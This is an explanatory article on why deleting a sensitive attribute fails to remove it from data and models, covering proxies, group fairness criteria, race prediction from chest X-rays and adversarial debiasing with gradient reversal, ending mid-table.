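# Removing sensitive attributes from learned representations: proxies, adversarial debiasing and disentanglement

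## Why deleting a sensitive attribute does not remove it

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic of a person, such as sex, race or age, that a decision about that person should not depend on. Lenders, insurers, employers and hospitals make many decisions about people with the help of machine-learning models. These models learn from past records, so they can reproduce any discrimination in them. One line of research tries to prevent this by rewriting the data about each person to remove the sensitive attribute while keeping the useful information, such as signs that a borrower will repay.

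Most of this research uses neural networks. The input X is the data the model receives about a person, such as a spreadsheet row, a photograph or a piece of text. A part of the model called the encoder turns X into a list of numbers, the representation Z, and the rest of the model predicts the outcome Y from Z. S is the sensitive attribute. In adversarial training, developers train the encoder together with a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict S from Z, and they adjust the encoder until the adversary fails. A probe is a new classifier trained on the finished representations to test whether S is still predictable. Leakage is how much better than chance a probe predicts S.

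A much simpler remedy, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the column that records the sensitive attribute S. It fails because other columns, alone or in combination, still predict S. These columns are called proxies.

### Postcodes, surnames and cars

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, use ZIP codes and ethnicity to explain why deleting a sensitive attribute fails. American neighbourhoods differ in their ethnic make-up, so a dataset that keeps ZIP codes still holds a good part of the information in the deleted ethnicity column.

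A US regulator has measured how well surname and location can stand in for race and ethnicity. Lenders other than mortgage lenders generally may not ask customers for their race, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) needs to know it to check those lenders for discrimination, so it guesses from surname and location. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the method and a test of it on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which the applicants had reported their race and ethnicity. For location, the method uses census figures for the applicant's immediate neighbourhood if the street address is exact, and for the ZIP code if it is not. For surname, it uses a census list which shows, for example, that 73% of people called Smith report being non-Hispanic White.

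By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a person belongs to a group, given their surname and where they live, is proportional to the group's share of people with that surname multiplied by the fraction of the group that lives in that place. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are White and 30% are Black, and the country's Black adults are five times as likely as its White adults to live in a certain district. The weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for Black, so the probability that a person with that surname in that district is Black is 1.5/2.2, or 68%, compared with 30% from the surname alone.

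Accuracy is a poor measure of such guesses. Only 6.2% of the applicants in the test were Black, so a rule that labels nobody Black would be right about 94% of the time without identifying a single Black applicant. The usual alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen Black applicant has a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen applicant who is not Black. Perfect sorting gives 1, while random guessing and the rule that labels nobody Black both give 0.5. The CFPB's guesses scored far above 0.5 for the four largest groups.

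| AUROC for guessing the group | Location only | Surname only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, both sources together reached only 0.68. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) also found that the strength of a proxy depends on the group. They estimated the race of borrowers on 267,212 small-business loans from the pandemic. ZIP codes worked better than surnames for Black borrowers, and surnames worked better for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Every method they tried counted too many White owners and too few Black ones. A model without the race column may therefore still infer race accurately enough to shift its average treatment of a group, while being wrong about many of the individuals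 in it.

Several attributes can together act as a proxy, even if each is a weak one alone. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2021), in *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder*, give the example of car insurance, where the colour and model of a car, combined with the driver's occupation, can bring gender back into the price. Suppose that equally many men and women buy insurance, and that men are 1.5 times as likely as women to own a certain car model and three times as likely to have a certain occupation. A customer with that car model is a man with probability 60%, and a customer with that occupation is a man with probability 75%. If the two attributes are independent within each sex, the odds that a customer with both is a man are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

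### Many weak clues

Browsing histories, medical records and images supply hundreds or thousands of features. Even if each feature is only weakly correlated with a sensitive attribute, a model can combine them to predict it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest. At the time of writing, these visits had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation was too small to identify anyone's gender on its own, but a whole browsing history contains many correlations of that size.

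As an idealised example, suppose the sensitive attribute S splits the population 50/50 and each yes/no feature agrees with S for 60% of people, with errors independent across features. A guess based on one feature is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of three features is right when at least two of them agree with S, which happens with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The vote is right about 85% of the time with 25 features and about 98% of the time with 101.

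This happens because the signal grows faster than the noise as n increases. On average, 0.6n features agree with S, which is 0.1n more than half, while the standard deviation of that count is only √(0.24n). The lead is therefore about 0.2√n standard deviations, or roughly one at 25 features and two at 101.

This makes it hard to remove the attribute by deleting its proxies too. If 76 of the 101 features were deleted, a simple vote among the remaining 25 would still guess the attribute correctly 85% of the time. Accuracy usually climbs more slowly with real features than in this example, because real features overlap and a near-copy of an existing clue adds little. On the other hand, a trained classifier can do better than a simple vote, because it gives the better clues more weight and can use combinations of them.

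Mutual information puts the same facts on a scale that does not depend on any particular classifier. For a representation Z and an attribute S it is

I(Z;S) = Σ P(z,s) log [ P(z,s) / (P(z)P(s)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values (for continuous Z, an integral replaces the sum over z). The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if Z and S had nothing to do with each other. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an attribute that splits 50/50 contains exactly one bit to be discovered. One of the 60% features carries 0.03 bits about S. The result of the 25-feature vote carries about 0.38 bits, and that of the 101-feature vote about 0.86. For representations with hundreds of continuous coordinates nobody can compute the sum directly, which is why researchers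 train probes instead. A successful probe proves that information about S is present. A failed one may only have been too weak to find it.

According to *Classification*, the sensitive attribute S is generally redundant in large feature spaces. If a model had used S and the developers delete it, training recovers the same information from other features and produces essentially the same function. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever improves accuracy, and wherever S helps to predict Y, its proxies do too. Medical images have no separate column for S that developers could delete, yet the chapter cites work that predicts gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

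### Proxies that also bear on the outcome

Some proxies provide no useful information beyond group membership, while others would matter to the decision even if all groups were alike. European insurers had to distinguish between them after the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against different prices for men and women in the Test-Achats case, with effect from 21 December 2012. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that using a direct stand-in for gender, such as shoe size, would be unlawful. According to Mondaq's *Guidelines on the practical impact of the Test-Achats judgment*, motor insurers could still use engine size because it is a risk factor in its own right, even though more men than women drive powerful cars.

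A feature is a pure proxy for S if it doesn't help predict Y once S is known, so that P(Y | feature, S) = P(Y | S). Shoe size presumably doesn't help predict accidents among drivers of the same sex, so for a car insurer it is a pure proxy for sex. Engine size may well help separate safer from riskier drivers even within each sex. An insurer that removes a pure proxy loses only the predictive value of S itself, but removing information about S from a feature like engine size can also damage information that the insurer has a legitimate use for.

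Many real features are hard to classify as either proxies or legitimate predictors because they are both. A postcode, for example, carries information about both ethnicity and insurance claims, and deleting columns cannot remove one and keep the other. Major motor insurers told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it in pricing. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues then analysed 6.1 million policies for the FCA in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. Premiums and claims costs were both higher in areas with a larger share of minority-ethnic residents. In Luton, where 43% of residents belong to ethnic minorities, the difference in premium was almost £300 before any adjustment. After adjustment for expected claims, age, type of area and policy features, £28 remained, on a premium of £627. Most of the gap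 therefore tracks expected cost. But the expected claims come from the insurers' own models, and the analysis is descriptive, so it cannot explain why costs differ between areas or whether the remaining £28 reflects ethnicity or some risk missing from the data.

### Three meanings of a fair decision

Whether a decision is fair to groups is a separate question from whether S can be predicted, and group fairness has several competing definitions. In the invented example below, a lender gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2 that estimates the probability of repayment, and approves everyone who scores 0.8. The table assumes we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender would not know.

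| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score 0.8, approved: would repay / would default | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Score 0.2, refused: would repay / would default | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 50% | 32% |
| Share approved | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (approved, among those who would repay) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive rate (approved, among those who would default) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |
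| Share who would repay, at score 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Share who would repay, at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions (Ŷ=1) in every group, so P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) is the same for every s. The lender fails this test because it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group, so P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=s) does not vary with s for either value of y. The lender also fails this test, since a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 50% chance in group B. Calibration by group requires that, in every group, a fraction r of the people with score r have a positive outcome, so P(Y=1 | score=r, S=s) = r. The lender passes this test, since 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 are creditworthy in both groups. When base rates differ, the three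 criteria generally conflict.

Each definition has known weaknesses. A company could satisfy demographic parity by accepting applicants from two groups at equal rates, even if it chose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcome is correct, which is doubtful when, for example, arrests are used to measure crime. *Classification* notes that ordinary training tends to produce calibration by group if the data contain group membership or allow the model to predict it. The group information that remains under unawareness therefore helps keep scores calibrated, and successfully removing it can undo that calibration.

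Of the three, demographic parity is the most closely tied to leakage. The lender's decisions leak S, because someone who saw only those decisions and guessed group A for each approval and group B for each refusal would be right for 130 of the 200 applicants. If Z contained no information about S, decisions computed from Z alone could not leak it either. Demographic parity would then hold, but equalized odds and calibration might not.

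### Representations that hide group membership

That guarantee is the idea behind *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which began the study of learned representations that hide group membership. The paper built on a proposal by Cynthia Dwork and others, in which an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, first transforms the data and vendors then train whatever classifiers they like on the result. The plan aims both to make decisions fair and to produce data that its owner can share safely, because a recipient who never sees S cannot reconstruct it. Cerrato and colleagues consider the second aim the stronger reason for the approach, since better-understood methods exist for making a single classifier's decisions fair. For either aim, the impartial party must know S in order to remove it, which unawareness does not require.

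The 2013 method describes each person by their closeness to a small set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the original data. Each person receives a weight for every prototype, larger for nearer ones, and these weights add up to 1. Training moves the prototypes to minimise the sum of three penalties, each scaled by an adjustable coefficient. The first is the difference between the two groups' average weights, summed over all prototypes. The second measures how badly the weights reconstruct the original data, and the third measures how badly they predict Y.

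Zemel and colleagues tested the method on credit records, on census data with sex as S and income as Y, and on the records of 147,473 patients. They also trained a linear predictor of S from the weights, an early version of a probe. On all three datasets, its accuracy was much closer to 0.5 than that of a predictor using the original features. In the census data, the average weight on any prototype differed between the sexes by at most 0.0027. They then imitated a second vendor with another purpose by using the census representation to predict age, which they had left out of its inputs. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the original data, while the gap between men and women in positive predictions shrank by more than 97%.

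These checks are weaker than they look because they concern averages. With two prototypes, for example, every woman might have weight 0.5 on the first, while half of the men have 0.1 and the other half have 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both sexes, so the first penalty is zero and a linear probe finds nothing. But a weight of exactly 0.5 identifies every woman, and a vendor who approves everyone with a weight above 0.7 would accept half of the men and no women. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe's result is specific to that way of predicting S. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn more generally, in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, that a recipient with more powerful models than those used to obscure the data may be able to recover the attribute.

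A claim to have removed the sensitive attribute S raises three questions. The first is whether the method removed every trace of S, only a difference in averages between groups, or only the information that a linear classifier can use. The second is whether the test used the adversary that the encoder had already learned to defeat or a new probe, and how powerful that model was. The third is how removal affected approval rates, error rates and calibration for each group, and overall accuracy.

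## Chest X-rays that reveal race and sex

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists had widely assumed nobody could do. To predict self-reported race, they trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in total: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford; and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. On new patients from the same collection, the networks identified Asian, Black and White patients with AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99.

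When the researchers tested each network on the other two collections, the AUROC was still between 0.91 and 0.98. A network that relied on a quirk of one hospital, such as a marker in the corner of its images, would probably have done much worse. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans (AUROC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

### No single visible cue

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the proxy by trying to predict race from each candidate alone. They also checked whether networks could still predict race from images after removing the candidate or holding it constant. Body mass index, for example, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the image networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body mass index.

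| What the model received | AUROC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Average brightness of the tissue | 0.50 |
| X-rays of patients with no finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| X-rays without the brightest pixels, where bone shows | 0.95–0.96 |
| X-rays at 160 × 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
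| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

The signal was spread across the image. The networks usually predicted race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. They still predicted it well after the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, which left images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. They did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels.

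These tests rule out each candidate as the sole explanation, but a combination of many weak clues could still produce the high scores. The combined test in the third row of the table used only what hospitals had recorded, and an image shows much more about a person's build than a body mass index does. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features may be partly responsible. Disease may also contribute. In one of their controls, a network trained on data with equal disease distributions had an AUROC of only 0.75 for Black patients. But balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set could also explain some of that drop.

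They concluded that it might be impossible to make medical models "colorblind" by removing race from the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) tested a simple way of removing it, which was to mask everything outside the lungs. On MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training images, race was about as predictable as before. On CheXpert, masking reduced the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.566, but also reduced the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between races stayed at about 0.08.

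### Imaging practice and other confounders

A confounder here is a characteristic that differs between racial groups and that a network can detect and use to predict race indirectly. One possible confounder is the way staff take the X-ray. They can send the beam through a standing patient from back to front, or through a patient in bed from front to back, often with a portable machine. If one group has more bedside X-rays than another, the view is a proxy for race.

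In 2024, Lotter connected such differences to missed diagnoses. According to *RadDiff* (2026), a paper on describing differences between sets of medical images in words, Lotter found that acquisition factors make patients of some races appear less abnormal to a model. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter reduced the difference in underdiagnosis by setting a separate decision threshold for each view. This method does not require removing race from the representation. If a model gives one view systematically lower disease scores, a lower threshold for that view compensates.

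Differences in how X-rays are taken are unlikely to fully explain why models can predict race from them. Gichoya and colleagues found that models still predicted race well when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site. But staff can use the same machine differently for different patients, so this check does not rule out every difference in how the images were taken.

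Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed how strong a confounder's effect can be. They used ultrasound videos of the heart, from which race was harder to predict than from X-rays. Networks trained on videos from Stanford predicted race with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 on Stanford videos and 0.63 to 0.71 on videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. For sex, the AUROCs were 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai.

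They then built datasets in which they controlled how strongly race and sex were linked. At a bias of 80%, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the non-White patients were women. Guessing "White" for every man and "non-White" for every woman would be right for 80% of each group, giving an AUROC of 0.80. At 100%, predicting race and predicting sex are the same task. When they varied the link with sex or age in this way, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

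In the original Cedars-Sinai data, men made up 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients. Knowing a patient's sex would therefore distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.52, so sex alone explains little of the race prediction there. Recorded illnesses separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the ultrasound videos did. Duffy and colleagues conclude that confounders could account for most of the race prediction in heart ultrasound, but they do not extend this conclusion to other kinds of image. The scores for chest X-rays are much higher, and nobody has identified a set of confounders that reproduces them.

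### Containing race and using it

A representation can contain race without the diagnosis depending on it. In a typical diagnostic network, the final layer computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the representation Z. A probe on the same representation learns its own weights.

Suppose that Z has two coordinates, both starting at 0. Disease adds 1 to each. Being in group A adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. If the diagnostic layer adds the two coordinates, every healthy patient scores 0 and every ill patient scores 2, whatever their group. Yet a probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gets 2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone else, so it identifies the group perfectly. If the diagnostic layer used only the first coordinate, a healthy patient in group A would get the same score as an ill patient in group B.

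Gichoya and colleagues also trained probes on disease models. The probes could predict race, which the researchers took as a sign that such models might use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why a probe's success does not imply that the model uses race. They froze four encoders and trained a new final layer on each to predict race from CheXpert images.

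| What the encoder had learned from | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The encoder trained on everyday photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet race could be predicted with probes from its representations as well as from those of the disease models. Information about race is apparently so widespread in the images that almost any detailed representation preserves some of it. Glocker and colleagues therefore treat a positive probe result as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses race.

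They tested in other ways whether the network used race or sex for diagnosis. First, they trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. This might have affected the diagnostic results if race helped with diagnosis, but the AUROC for disease hardly changed. Then they examined the main directions of variation in the representation. In the joint network, sex dominated the strongest direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles to each other, which suggests that the network largely separated disease from sex and race.

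Glocker and colleagues' comparison of error rates was less reassuring. Among CheXpert patients who had a finding, the disease model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients as having none when it used one decision threshold for everyone. This difference disappeared when they resampled the test patients to equalise age and disease rates across races. But the model still detected fewer cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, at 72%, than in White patients, at 78%, or Asian patients, at 80%. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warn that their methods could miss weak links. Systematic errors in the training labels could also produce such a gap.

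### Fairness gaps and transfer to new hospitals

Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and others extended the probing to more diseases and to images of the skin and retina in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). Their disease models contained substantial information about age, race and sex. MIT News (2024) reports that the models that predicted these attributes most accurately also had the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups, known as fairness gaps. The researchers suggest that the models may use demographic shortcuts, such as treating signs of a patient's race as evidence about disease because the two were correlated in the training data.

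Comparing many models gives stronger evidence that they use the attribute than a single probe score does. The result is still a correlation, and differences between the datasets or diseases could affect both quantities. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* addresses this with a method called shortcut testing, which changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether its fairness metrics change too. The paper found that models often encode age or sex, but that this doesn't always make their predictions unfair.

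Yang, Zhang and their co-authors also tested whether models that had been made fair on their original data stayed fair on new datasets. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, they did not do so consistently. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore cannot assume the correction will work for its own patients. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough.

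### Similar leakage, different errors

Creating a shortcut deliberately is a more direct way to distinguish whether a model uses an attribute from whether it encodes it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, did this with sex and pleural effusion in 10,000 CheXpert images. In the biased training set, 4,975 of the 5,000 images of women showed an effusion, compared with 25 of the 5,000 images of men, so a model could classify 99.5% of the training images correctly from sex alone. In the balanced training set, half of the images of each sex showed an effusion. The researchers then evaluated both models on the same kind of test set, with equal numbers of men and women among patients with an effusion and among those without.

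With the ResNet50 architecture, a linear probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.924 from the biased model and 0.909 from the balanced one. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and disease. It was about 26% for the biased model, worse than tossing a coin, and substantially higher for the balanced model. Balancing the data greatly reduced the model's reliance on sex but left almost as much information about sex in the representation.

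Leakage differed more between the two models with another architecture, InceptionV3, where the probe's AUROC was 0.877 for the biased model and 0.758 for the balanced one. Leakage can therefore decline along with shortcut use, but the size of the decline depends on the architecture, and no one could have told from the ResNet50 scores alone which model was safer.

OSCAR, the paper's method, tests whether a diagnostic model uses information about sex by comparing the image regions that matter to different models. It ranks the regions by their importance to the diagnostic model and to a separate model that predicts sex. It then measures the correlation between the two rankings after removing what they share with the balanced diagnostic model's ranking. For the biased ResNet50 this correlation was at least 0.90, and it moved towards zero as the training data became more balanced. The correlation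 doesn't prove that the model uses information about sex, because two models can rely on the same region for different reasons, but it distinguished the models much better than the probe did.

### Medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, often by training a small classifier on its representations. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared one such model for chest X-rays with radiologists. The model's representation revealed far more about patients' demographics than radiologists could infer. The model also missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'. These results show that demographic encoding and unfairness occurred together, but not that one caused the other.

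Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure the link between encoding a patient characteristic and using it for diagnosis. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and nine pretrained models, six of which had not been pretrained on those images. For each of the six, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained the diagnostic classifier and recorded how much its AUROC fell.

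| Attribute | Probe's AUROC before removal | Average fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing information about heart failure reduced diagnostic performance at least ten times as much as removing sex or race, even though heart failure was harder to predict. The loss depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding being diagnosed. Heart failure often occurs with an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, whereas sex is only weakly related to most of the findings. Removing race hardly changed the average gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest diagnostic AUROC, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

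The experiment covers only linear use of race and sex. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more complex diagnostic model might have used them. The racial gap is also hard to interpret, because the best and worst of four groups will differ by chance even if a model works equally well for all of them. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated this effect for 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public encoders. In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap in AUROC between racial groups was 0.060, and chance alone would produce about 0.046. None of the 117 gaps was statistically significant, although the test could have missed modest differences.

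False positive rates, however, differed significantly between racial groups in MIMIC-CXR for 107 of the 117 classifiers, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. This is compatible with the AUROC results because AUROC within a group depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score in one group leaves its AUROC unchanged but puts more of its X-rays without the finding above a shared threshold. The differences persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained encoders on racially balanced data, and even when they used an encoder with random weights. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether changing it would help.

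A high probe score therefore means different things for the two aims of fair representations, safe sharing and fair decisions. If a hospital wants to share representations without revealing race, a high score is direct evidence of failure, because any recipient could train the same probe. If it wants fair diagnoses, the score only identifies a risk to investigate by measuring error rates and running experiments that change the data or the representation. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that signs of disease can reveal group membership if the disease is more common in one group, so a probe for race could score well above chance even on a model that encodes only disease.

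## Learning Not to Learn: training image features against an adversary

If every dog in a training set of animal photographs is light and every cat is dark, a network can learn to tell them apart by colour alone, and may later mistake a black dog for a cat. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses an adversary to keep such an attribute, S, out of a network's representation of images. (This is a different team from the one that studied chest X-ray foundation models.) S is colour in some of the experiments and age or gender in others.

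The system has three parts: the encoder f, which produces Z = f(X); the label head g, which predicts the answer Y, such as "dog", from Z; and the bias head h, which is the adversary. Training requires a value of S for every image. After training, the developers can discard h, and nobody needs to know S to use the network.

### From mutual information to a contest

Kim and colleagues start from a loss with two parts, which training should make as small as possible:

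E[L(Y, g(Z))] + λ·I(S;Z).

The first term is the task loss, where L is the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer) and E is the average over the training images. The second term is the mutual information between S and Z, weighted by λ.

Mutual information is also a difference between two uncertainties, I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z). The entropy H(S) measures the uncertainty about S before observing Z, and H(S|Z) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Z reveals S completely, H(S|Z) is zero. H(S) depends only on the data, so the encoder can reduce the mutual information only by increasing H(S|Z).

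Nobody can compute H(S|Z) exactly for a neural network, because that requires the true probability P(S|Z) of each value of S given Z. Kim and colleagues replace it with the adversary's own estimate, Q(S|Z). The replacement is accurate only if Q is close to P, so h must learn to predict S as well as it can. Its error is the bias-prediction loss, L_B = E[−log Q(S|Z)]. The full objective is then

min over f and g, max over h, of E[L(Y, g(Z))] + λ·E[Σ Q(s|Z) log Q(s|Z)] − μ·L_B,

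where the sum runs over the values of S and μ is a second adjustable weight. This is a minimax objective, in which two sides pull the same quantity in opposite directions. Because L_B has a minus sign, h maximises the objective by predicting S well, while f minimises it by making h predict badly.

The middle part is the entropy term, and only f is trained on it. It depends on how confident h is, not on whether h is right. For an attribute with two values, it is −0.06 when h gives one of them a probability of 99%, −0.58 at 73% and −0.69 at 50%. Minimising it therefore pushes the encoder towards representations that leave h undecided. The bias-prediction term compares h's estimate with the true S and pushes the encoder to make h wrong. On its own, this term could make h confidently wrong about everyone, which would give h an enormous loss but let anyone recover S perfectly by reversing h's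 answers.

The mutual information formula does not itself require the encoder to increase L_B. Kim and colleagues add this because they expect it to help, and it has a weakness. The loss is the sum of two quantities,

L_B = H(S|Z) + KL(P‖Q),

where the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far h's estimates are from the true probabilities. The encoder can increase L_B by removing information about S, which raises the first quantity. It can also rearrange the information so that h misreads it, which raises only the second. A new probe can then recover S, as experiments on tweets have shown.

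### Gradient reversal

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and each update moves the weight against the gradient to reduce the loss. The difficulty is that h should reduce L_B while f should increase it.

Gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and others had developed to help networks cope with new kinds of data, does both in one pass. It places an extra layer between f and h. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this layer as an identity function with a negative gradient. During forward propagation, the layer passes Z to the adversary unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by a negative number before the gradient reaches the encoder.

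As an example of one update, suppose the encoder produces a single number, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights and both inputs are 1, so z = 2. The adversary estimates the probability that S = 1 as σ(0.5z), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns any number into a probability. Its estimate is σ(1) = 0.731, and the true value of S is 1.

1. The adversary's loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.
2. The gradient of this loss with respect to 0.5z is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269.
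3. The gradient with respect to z is half of that, −0.134, so a larger z would help the adversary.
4. The reversal layer turns −0.134 into +0.134.
5. Both inputs are 1, so each encoder weight receives a gradient of 0.134. With a step size of 1, both weights fall from 1 to 0.866.

Now z is 1.731, and with its weight unchanged, the adversary would give S = 1 a probability of 0.704. Without the reversal, the encoder's weights would have risen to 1.134 and the probability to 0.757. But the same update also raises the adversary's weight from 0.5 to 1.038. With both changes its estimate is 0.858, so it predicts S better for this person than it did before the update. For a person with S = 0, the signs are opposite and the encoder's update pushes z up. If training works, the z values of the two groups gradually move together until the adversary cannot separate them.

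### Planted biases

Kim and colleagues tested the method by planting biases in image collections. Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit had its own colour, with some random variation. In the test images, the colours were unrelated to the digits. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020) list the results in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*. When the colours varied least, an ordinary network recognised 48% of the test digits and Learning Not to Learn recognised 82%. When they varied most, the figures were 87% and 96%. In most settings, the method also did slightly better than a network that saw all the images in greyscale.

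*Learning Not to Learn* also compares its method with an older adversarial method from *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018), which it calls BlindEye. BlindEye trains an adversary in the usual way, but trains the encoder to minimise a confusion loss rather than rewarding it for making the adversary wrong. This loss is the average of −log Q(s|Z) over all possible values of S, and is smallest when the adversary assigns every value equal probability. On the coloured digits, BlindEye scored 68% in the hardest setting and 92% in the easiest.

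For the second test, Kim and colleagues sorted 16,785 photographs of pets into TB1, which contained bright dogs and dark cats, and TB2, which contained dark dogs and bright cats. They trained on one set and tested on the other, so any reliance on colour would lead to mistakes.

| Accuracy on dogs and cats | Trained on TB1, tested on TB2 | Trained on TB2, tested on TB1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.750 | 0.665 |
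| Greyscale images | 0.837 | 0.719 |
| Gradient reversal alone | 0.836 | 0.781 |
| BlindEye | 0.853 | 0.781 |
| BlindEye with gradient reversal | 0.894 | 0.861 |
| Learning Not to Learn, without gradient reversal | 0.885 | 0.863 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.903 | 0.873 |

Greyscale helped less than it had with the digits, because a bright dog is still bright in greyscale. In the table, BlindEye with gradient reversal came within about one percentage point of Learning Not to Learn. Both methods make the adversary's predictions uncertain and wrong, so most of the gain seems to come from combining these two aims, whichever formula is used.

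The third test used photographs of film actors from the website IMDb. The set EB1 had women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, and EB2 reversed the ages. One group of networks learned to recognise gender while unlearning age, and another learned to recognise age while unlearning gender.

| Accuracy on faces | Ordinary training | BlindEye | Learning Not to Learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, trained on EB1, tested on EB2 | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.680 |
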